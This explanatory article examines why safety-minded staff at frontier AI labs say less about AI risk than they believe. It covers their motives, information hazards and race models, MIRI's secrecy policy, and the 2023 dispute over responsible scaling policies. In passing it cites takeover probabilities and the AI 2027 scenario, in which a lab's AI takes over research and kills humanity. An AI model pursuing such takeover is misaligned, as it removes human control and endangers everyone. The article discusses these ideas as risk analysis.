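# Strategic Reticence about AI Risk among Safety-Minded Staff at Frontier AI Labs

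## What it means for lab staff to hold back on AI risk, and why they do it

Strategic reticence about AI risk means choosing to say less about the dangers of AI than one believes, because one expects restraint to do more good than candour. The issue is most acute at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff think AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control from it, and took the job partly to make that less likely. They have to decide how much of their worry to voice, and to whom.

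Many lab employees speak openly about AI risk. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs called for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That same month, though, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the people building the technology speak bluntly in private and "in more careful ways, publicly".

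Reticence is strategic only if a person thinks the danger is greater than they suggest in public, is free to say so, and holds back because they expect that to help. Hiding a view merely to stay popular at work is a related behavior that social scientists call preference falsification, which means misstating one's view in public because of how one expects others to react.

### Forms

Silence is the simplest form of reticence. Employees of the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. One person confided that their lab lacked the means to contain an artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most tasks at least as well as a human), although the lab thought such a system might be near. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report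 Says* (Perrigo, 2024) relayed the worry without naming the person or their employer, because Gladstone had withheld both names.

Understatement is harder to spot, since the speaker does mention the danger. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue between habryka and OliviaJ, gives the example of telling people "there's some chance of catastrophe" when one thinks catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Neither participant was lab staff; habryka runs the web forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ worked on AI policy in Washington. OliviaJ added that tone can understate the danger even when the words are accurate. A speech about balancing AI's immense potential against its immense risks contains no falsehood, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die".

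Jargon also makes the risk sound milder. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "alignment". Most people who use the technical terms are probably not hiding anything, and the essay *KISS AI Safety* attributes the habit to familiarity. Jargon counts as reticence only when the speaker chooses it so that fewer listeners will grasp how serious the risk is.

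Another form of reticence is to stress a milder risk. OliviaJ admitted being tempted, in policy meetings, to mention extinction briefly and then move on to whatever was "inferentially closest and still true", typically terrorists or foreign adversaries misusing AI, or the use of AI to make biological weapons. These are real concerns, but a listener would come away with the wrong idea of what worried the speaker most.

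People can also hold back on policy by backing a modest measure and leaving out the stronger one they would prefer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, gives California's failed bill SB 1047 as an example. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules.

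### Four motives, and what each depends on

Jeremie Harris, the chief executive of Gladstone AI, told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in the company expected to lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, reasoned similarly in a reply to *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025). He disagreed with the public statements under discussion, and he also expected that making them would either go unnoticed or reduce his impact inside the lab. People in the field call this approach the inside game, which means trying to change a company or government from within by keeping the trust of its decision-makers.

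Staying quiet to keep influence inside a lab is worthwhile only if the person has influence over something that matters and at some point uses it, even at the risk of losing it. That influence must also do more good than the public statement would have done, counting any encouragement it would have given to colleagues. There is some reason to doubt that concerned staff have such influence. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, commenting on Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, wrote that most staff who worried about extinction and left had simply felt sidelined or unhappy. This is one insider's impression of one company, but it suggests that people can work at a lab without having much say in its decisions.

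The second motive for holding back is to keep credibility with policymakers. OliviaJ had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk, and other staffers had advised against raising the subject, without citing particular cases. This restraint works if speaking bluntly would hurt the speaker's credibility more than it would help the listener understand, and if the trust it preserves later helps win stronger measures. It fails badly if the listener is already more worried than the speaker seems. Soares recalls a dinner where other guests ventured that AI might help Iran with nuclear material, and an elected official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out.

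In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI describes a larger test. Policy experts had told the group that politicians would not listen to warnings about extinction. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on it anyway, and 112 backed its campaign. One commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, and found little sign that the handful he looked up had made the issue a priority. The support is evidence against the claim that lawmakers will not listen, but it doesn't show that they will legislate, which was part of the reason for the advice to be moderate.

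People also hold back to avoid sounding alarmist or feeding hype. habryka recalled that for about five years AI governance specialists had argued most loudly for keeping existential risk out of the media, fearing that it would "make us look like clowns". habryka thought that the public warnings of 2023 finally moved policy, and that they could have come at least a year earlier. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken that loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Lab staff face an added difficulty because warning that their product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners will take the warning as advertising.

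Holding back for this reason makes sense only if frank talk of extinction puts people off and a calmer message wins their support for the same protections. The best evidence for the first claim is a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that, after participants read about various AI harms, extinction ranked last for willingness to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. The trial doesn't settle the second claim, because people moved to act by stories about jobs or deepfakes may demand remedies that do nothing about extinction. It also doesn't show whether the public would believe an engineer who raised the alarm about their own employer's work.

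The last motive is to avoid speeding up a race. If rivals or governments learn how close powerful AI is, they may spend heavily to get there first. That would make the news an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a field that long worked as quietly as possible for this reason. It notes that the fear had some basis, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, written as a warning, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Silence helps only if rivals don't already know, everyone else who knows also keeps quiet, and the news is more likely to make people hurry than to make them careful. The first condition gets harder to meet once companies announce their own ambitions.

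### What looks the same from outside

An employee who never mentions extinction may not expect it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that Yann LeCun, while chief AI scientist at Meta, called existential-risk concerns "complete B.S." It also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, worries more about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of very strong AI. Both men's positions can be explained without assuming hidden fear. Many others have no firm view. "For most people in the world, their job is just a job," leogao wrote, and thought this true of much of OpenAI, which had roughly doubled in size each year. The silence of a large workforce is therefore weak evidence of anything. An employee can also both disagree and hold back strategically, as Nanda did.

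People who are uncertain about AI risk hedge when they talk about it, and an impatient listener can mistake this for evasion. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone with that estimate who calls the risk small but serious is reporting their belief accurately, while someone who privately thinks the chance is one in two would be understating theirs by saying the same thing.

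Confidentiality differs from reticence because the speaker did not choose the limit, or chose it only by signing a contract. It mostly covers facts, such as what an unreleased model can do or when training starts. It rarely explains why someone declines to say whether they think AI might kill everyone, though confidentiality and reticence are hard to tell apart when that opinion rests on confidential facts.

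Staff who hold back because they fear legal consequences or outside criticism are protecting themselves. Their legal worries had grounds in 2025, when *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* described staff relying on patchy state laws, with no dedicated protection. As for criticism, an employee who expects hostile readers to search each post for a damaging line may decide that posting is not worth the trouble.

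### How anyone can know about a gap

Establishing a gap requires comparing what a person says in private with what they say in public. Private views are hard to find out, and each method of finding them out has its own bias.

Named first-person statements are the best evidence about motive, because only the speaker knows why they held back. But they are also the most carefully composed. Authors choose what to admit, and may mistake a comfortable reason for the real one. Some also show drafts to their employers. When Joe Carlsmith announced he was moving from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he shared the post with both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. He told readers he had shared it, but other authors may not disclose this.

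People who leave have less to lose by talking. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that staff there understood the dangers well and were racing anyway. But people who leave tend to be more alarmed or more disappointed than their colleagues, and leogao's account of OpenAI suggests that many worried people never join. A reader who assumed that all staff shared the views of those who quit would overestimate the hidden worry.

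Confirmation from current colleagues helps with this, and Nolan reported that two of them confirmed what Coxon said. But these colleagues volunteered to speak, and those who think the leaver is wrong have good reason to say nothing. The ones who do speak can also vouch for their own beliefs much better than for everyone else's.

Confidential interviews remove most of the risk of talking, which is why Gladstone AI heard things that its sources had not said in public. But outsiders cannot check who spoke or what the interviewers left out, and Gladstone was making a case for government action. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also cannot compare what they said in private with what they have said in public. An anonymous survey could at least ask people about both. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited staff at six companies to take one and promised a report on the findings.

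### Twenty-five interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers the most systematic look at how freely researchers talk among themselves. It examines the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research and then improving themselves ever faster, known as an intelligence explosion. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The interviewers found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, promised them anonymity, and let them review their quotes before publication.

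Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed the prospect and that the company encouraged this. One company scientist had been impressed that leaders knew of the worries and "talk openly about them". Another company scientist said that in universities "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. Academics gave similar accounts. A doctoral student said that people who raised such ideas there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of the culture.

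In these accounts, academics face the social penalty for discussing AI risk, while lab staff seem to talk about it freely with each other. The academics' reticence looks more like preference falsification, or plain scepticism, than a strategy for reducing risk. Any holding back by lab staff would have to consist of telling outsiders less than they tell colleagues over lunch. Field and colleagues did not ask about this difference, so we cannot tell from their interviews how large it is. The sample is also small and far from random. Only one in seven invited researchers took part, and people who dislike discussing the subject were presumably more likely to decline. The first author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers.

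The interviews suggest that the staff's edge in knowledge over outsiders may come to matter more. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether labs would release models able to speed up AI research, half expected the companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. If that half is right, outsiders will have fewer chances to judge the most advanced systems for themselves and will depend more on what staff choose to tell them.

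## Staying quiet about how near powerful AI is, to avoid speeding a race

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab sees results that convince her that AI will be able to do most AI research within two years. If she says so in public, a rival company or a government may believe her, spend more to build such AI first, and cut back on safety work to save time.

A lab employee who says powerful AI is near can speed up a race only if her listeners learn something new, are able to act on it, and respond by hurrying. A rival lab with similar results of its own learns nothing new. Acting takes money, chips and skilled staff, or authority over people who have them. A government that learned powerful AI was two years away could start a crash programme, but it could also impose restrictions or propose a treaty.

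Few people are both able to speed up AI development and unaware of how near powerful AI is. Rival labs and the governments that watch them closely are best able to speed it up, but they are also the most likely to know already. Outsiders would learn the most, but few of them can build anything. The main exceptions are rich or powerful people and institutions that haven't been paying attention. These included nearly every government and investor in 2010, but far fewer by 2026.

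### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes several kinds of hazard. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a capable team that hears of a fission bomb may work out the details alone. The attention hazard matters most for AI timelines. It arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person looking for a way to do harm has too many options to explore, and experts who keep discussing one of them shorten the search.

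Staying quiet may still help avoid speeding a race, even though anyone can already read about powerful AI. An investor in the early 2010s could have found plenty of predictions of human-level AI, mixed in with predictions about fusion power and flying cars. When serious researchers treated human-level AI as urgent, they gave the investor a reason to pick it out.

Bostrom also warned that a rival who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. An employee who keeps quiet about a breakthrough to avoid a race also protects her employer's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which she intended.

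Bostrom (2017) returned to the subject in a paper on openness in AI development, where he worried that sharing code and algorithms would bring competitors level with each other. If making an advanced system safe took an extra six months at the end of development, a leader with rivals close behind could not spend those months without losing the lead. He thought that sharing forecasts and assessments of current capabilities might also intensify the race, but that it would help governments and the public prepare, and he tentatively judged wider foresight to be good on balance. The Future of Life Institute, summarising his view, distinguished technical information from strategic information, which includes goals and timelines. An employee who says that powerful AI is near is sharing strategic information, so the case for her silence is weaker than the case for keeping code secret.

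### The fission results of 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physicists faced a similar decision just before the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists then needed to know whether each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms. If it did, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard did not want Germany to learn this from published research.

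In February 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying whether uranium fission releases extra neutrons, and suggested that they might withhold the answer. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the problem at Columbia University in New York, disliked the idea but agreed to delay his papers. Joliot-Curie refused. His group reported the extra neutrons in *Nature* in March, and in April estimated that each fission released three or four. The Columbia physicists then published too. Within about a week of the April paper, German physicists had alerted the education ministry and the army to the possible uses of uranium, and officials had first met in Berlin to discuss them.

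As Szilard had feared, German officials learned something new, could pay for research, and chose to start a programme. But silence from Paris would only have delayed this, because Hahn and Strassmann had made their discovery in Berlin and German physicists could count neutrons themselves.

Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 the Columbia group found that sufficiently pure graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi objected angrily, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite in early 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, mainly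 from a plant in Norway that Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers later attacked. The programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

Popular accounts give Fermi's silence much of the credit, since a published figure would have given Bothe a reason to check his own. According to the historian Mark Walker, however, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the problem of impurities, and army officials decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. Fermi's figure might have strengthened Hanle's case, but the army would still have had to pay for the graphite.

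Secrecy worked as well as it did partly because few people had to cooperate. Only a handful of laboratories could make the measurement, they published in a few journals, and from the summer of 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit asked American authors to hold back sensitive papers. The war had also made clear whom to hide the results from. The physicists were hiding a precise number that was hard to measure, whereas they could no longer have hidden the idea of a bomb, which nuclear physicists everywhere were already discussing.

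In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had vanished from American and British journals. He correctly inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

German secrecy hurt everyone else, because the Americans did not know how far behind Germany was. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives this uncertainty as one reason the United States put development ahead of safety. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein had signed a letter in 1939, drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done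 nothing for the bomb."

### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can skimp on safety to finish sooner. They were surprised to find that the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

This result seems to support silence, but it depends on an assumption that the best-performing team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed it. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system. Each has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

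e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If the first state leads by half a unit of performance, it wins about 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when *m* is 10. The winner's technology works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A loser that escapes disaster still gets something, though less if the two states are bitter enemies.

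A state racing to build powerful AI can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, but this makes the prize less likely to be worth having. Learning a rival's capability can make a state more careful or less. If two states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of catching up. They cut safety drastically to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this added danger outweighs the benefit of discovering a wide gap only when leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

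Whether the model supports silence about AI thus depends on how much a small lead is worth, and nobody has measured *m* for AI. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly may think a lead of a few months would decide the race, and so has more reason to hide who is ahead than someone who expects rivals to copy each advance within months.

There is also some experimental evidence that a developer that learns a rival is ahead may not calmly give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with varying levels of maximum risk, and found that falling behind drove them toward the unsafe option. The effect may depend on the size of the gap, since a player who is slightly behind can still hope to win.

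Neither model fits the engineer's case exactly, because both describe what happens when a fixed set of competitors learn about each other. An engineer who says that powerful AI is near may not reveal who is winning, but she may bring in competitors who had not planned to take part. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also increase the danger. That finding is more relevant to someone who worries about attracting attention to AI than the one about information.

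### MIRI's caution, and the charge that it backfired

MIRI, the non-profit that Soares leads, is not a lab, but it warned about AI long before most lab staff entered the field, and its habits influenced many of them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

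MIRI was researching how to build an advanced AI that reliably did what its designers wanted, and it feared that this research might also make advanced AI easier to build. In the update, MIRI gave two examples from mathematics to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up, so an AI safety idea of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its ideas would resemble.

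The policy had practical motives too. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas before checking how dangerous they were, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where nobody expected to share the results. MIRI also thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. It accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with other researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

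MIRI also noted in the update that secrecy of this kind matters less if powerful AI is close, because new theoretical ideas would not have time to influence how companies build it. MIRI kept the policy because its staff disagreed about timelines and did not want to count on them being short. An employee who is sure that powerful AI is two years away can't easily use this reason to justify staying silent.

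The 2018 policy covered research results, but MIRI was also cautious in its public writing. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI and was speaking for himself, wrote in 2026 that the group had tried for more than 20 years to avoid messages that could shorten timelines. He had been there for 13 of those years, and called this "literally one of the top annoying things constraining everything I've written". He added that MIRI did not think it had a trove of insights, but had taken great care not to contribute to a race by accident. Few people have described this motive so plainly in the first person. Bensinger did not say what he had left out, so readers cannot judge whether the omissions slowed anyone down.

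The blogger Scott Alexander thought that MIRI had helped start the race. During a 2026 argument with Bensinger about Anthropic, he wrote that MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also warned that superintelligence might destroy the world, but Alexander thought a more strategic group would have considered that investors might pay less attention to the warning.

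Bensinger replied that this was a myth that had spread because it was funny and because Altman was good at spreading stories that helped him. He did not think MIRI had sped up AI on net, and thought that if it had, the effect was small.

Parts of Alexander's story are well supported. DeepMind's founders got to know Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name. Altman wrote in 2023 that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman had something to gain from crediting his best-known critic, and DeepMind might well have found other backers. A full account would also have to include the people MIRI persuaded to work on safety. Alexander's history of who met whom is plausible, but his case that powerful AI will arrive sooner because of MIRI is much weaker.

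### Two former insiders who published forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He relied mainly on public trends in computing power and algorithms, so a rival lab would have learned little from his numbers, but other readers learned that an insider was confident in the forecast. He urged the United States to protect its labs from Chinese espionage and to reach superintelligence first, and he expected the government to end up running the effort. He also launched an investment fund based on his forecast.

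People who stay quiet to avoid a race have good reason to fear essays like Aschenbrenner's, in which he told powerful readers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near and that they should hurry. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The commission already had its own reasons to worry about China, so the timing does not show that Aschenbrenner influenced it. But its recommendation is evidence that an official body could take AGI seriously and respond by proposing to race.

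Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, took a different approach in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up. In one ending the company keeps racing and its AI kills humanity, and in the other the company slows down in time. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that even the second ending was a "terrifying path" and not a goal to aim for. He also expected competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations.

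The US vice president, J.D. Vance, was one of his readers. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance for a podcast episode about deportations, tariffs and religion (RealClearReligion, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Douthat also asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would carry on while the United States stopped, and worried that Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese influence.

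In a footnote to MIRI's essay calling for more courage, Soares wrote that some of his friends thought this reply was a bad sign, because Vance seemed intent on a suicidal race. Soares thought it was a good sign, because Vance was engaging with the real problem and had stopped treating AI as an ordinary industry threatened by over-eager regulators.

Both readings could be right, because an official can understand that AI might escape control and still think it worse to fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Vance's answer should not be attributed to *AI 2027*, because he had already said in a Paris speech two months before the scenario came out that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If the scenario changed anything, it made him more willing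 to discuss a pause, and he raised an objection that any supporter of a pause would have to answer anyway.

### After companies announced their own dates

OpenAI itself once considered publicising a model less to avoid speeding a race. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters with good track records how different choices about the launch would affect "acceleration risk", meaning the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the forecasters expected waiting another six months to reduce this risk, as would publicising the model less than GPT-3. But OpenAI had also learned from recent launches that a quiet approach could have limited effect when people could easily try a new ability themselves. It didn't name the launches, though ChatGPT, released as a low-key research preview in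 November 2022, fits the description.

Later that year Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, argued for telling outsiders more. He had helped set up ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team had just published some of its results on GPT-4 and Claude, but not the transcripts or the details of the AI agents it had tested. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

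Christiano thought disclosure would do only modest harm because the people advancing AI fastest already understood the models and were short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not help them much. Policymakers and the wider public understood the models less well, so the same information would change their behaviour more. He also expected part of any speed-up to reverse itself, because early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. For AI agents, he estimated that each day gained would be offset by half a day's slowdown later. He called his overall ratio a "wild guess" and had encouraged the team to do this work, so the ratio deserves little weight, but his point about who learns the most from a disclosure does not depend on it.

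Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expected them to race about as hard as they could regardless. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American labs were doing even if the American public did not, and noted that the Manhattan Project had kept its secret from Congress.

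Companies have since removed most of the remaining secrecy about timing. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second. Rivals and governments can read on the company's website when OpenAI expects to automate its research, so an employee who says in public that she expects the same thing gives them very little new reason to hurry.

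An engineer could still reveal something by privately confirming her company's target. Many people dismiss such targets as marketing, and a sceptical minister might start to believe this one if she said that internal results supported it. Whether that would speed up a race depends on what the minister did next, as it did with Vance. Technical details are more dangerous, because a rival could save months by learning which training method worked or which promising one had failed, much as Bothe could have used Fermi's figure for graphite. Staff have good reason to keep such details private, and their contracts generally require it.

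Wanting to avoid speeding a race gives an employee little reason to hide her opinion that the technology might kill people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public. If the most worried staff also say nothing, rivals will still learn from the company when it aims to build powerful AI, and the public will hear that date without a warning about the danger.

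## The 2023 dispute over whether holding back is lying

In autumn 2023, critics within AI safety accused some of their colleagues of lying. These colleagues thought the world would be safer if AI development stopped, but campaigned for something milder. Lab staff, grant-makers and independent researchers argued over how much of a belief someone can leave out before it is fair to call them dishonest.

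### A middle way between a pause and doing nothing

The milder measure was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published rules for what safety measures it must have in place before developing more capable AI. ARC Evals, the testing team that Paul Christiano had helped set up, developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The team later became the non-profit METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023.

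Six months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. ARC, the non-profit that housed the team, described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. An RSP is in effect a conditional pause. The company keeps building until tests show that a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and then it stops unless it has the required safeguards. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can accept this because they expect the tests will never show such a danger.

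Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, ran ARC at the time. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he guessed that very good RSPs could cut the risk about tenfold. He thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered computing hardware would cut it further, but that it would be costly and governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chips would keep improving during the pause, developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some might move to countries with laxer rules. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

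Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world was not ready for very advanced AI and that he would pause development everywhere if it were up to him. He backed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a compromise that people who thought the risk was lower could also support. He hoped that wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions would make it easier to pass good regulation.

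Of the three, only Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its RSP, worked at a frontier lab. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), he praised pause campaigners for building public support but thought their demand was too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should press companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He expected companies to accept strict rules for future models more readily than rules that cost them money immediately. Governments would then make the rules compulsory, and a developer whose model might be able to take over would have to stop until it understood the model well enough to rule that out.

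### The accusation

On 24 October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that they had discussed a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians, too many of whom had described the same approach. These people thought that stopping AI progress would be wonderful but was infeasible, so they promoted what seemed feasible and kept quiet about the rest to be taken seriously, while avoiding outright falsehoods.

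Leahy and Alfour's case against this approach has four premises:

1. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the speaker intends.
2. Many people in AI safety believe that AI progress should already have stopped, but are much louder in their support for RSPs.
3. They do this to gain influence, so they are lying for personal gain.
4. The cost falls on those who say plainly that AI progress should stop, because listeners conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them.

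Leahy and Alfour wanted everyone who held the belief to state it publicly. They imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy announcing that AI progress should stop and that there was otherwise more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the labs would repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Some people felt confined by the Overton window, the range of opinions one can voice without being dismissed as extreme. Leahy and Alfour replied to them that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

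They also thought people should be honest even if honesty seemed to make catastrophe more likely, which rejects strategic reticence outright. Leahy and Alfour's practical argument was that people are bad at predicting the results of their own politicking, that junior staff copy their leaders, and that every evasion makes the next one more acceptable. This argument will be less persuasive to people who trust their own forecasts of what a public statement would do.

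### What the accused had said

Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". Christiano replied beneath their post that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He linked to his essay on RSPs, which he had written the week before because several people had asked for it. The essay said that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, which was very nearly the admission Leahy and Alfour wanted. Hubinger wrote that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button".

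Christiano had been open about the danger too. That month the campaign group ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, had a truck circling London's Parliament Square. According to Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, the truck played a video in which Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 percent chance of doom overall. The back of the truck carried an attack on responsible scaling. Neyman saw the video as an attack on Christiano, while habryka thought it mostly used him as a credible source.

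Some defenders of RSPs worried that if campaigners used frank statements against the people who made them, company leaders would learn to say less. Others answered that leaders should be honest about such a grave risk no matter how campaigners use their words. Leaders do owe the public that honesty, but the worry about incentives still matters for campaigners who want more leaders to speak.

The critics had a better case against ARC Evals' proposal than against Christiano himself. Joe Collman, a commenter, thought the proposal implied that a pause was not even worth discussing, because it described RSPs as pragmatic without weighing the alternatives. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, had called the accusation misleading and needlessly hostile, but he agreed that ARC Evals should have said its conclusion was not entirely obvious.

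Another commenter on Christiano's essay proposed that every detailed policy document state the measure its authors would ideally want as well as the one they were pushing for. This would take a sentence or two, and policymakers who never read online forums would then know both.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the traditional philosophical definition, a person lies by asserting something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Misleading is causing a false belief without saying anything false. In a well-known example, men hunting Saint Athanasius met him on a river, failed to recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. He misled them by truthfully replying that Athanasius was not far away. Withholding means not volunteering what one knows, which may leave the listener ignorant without giving them any false belief.

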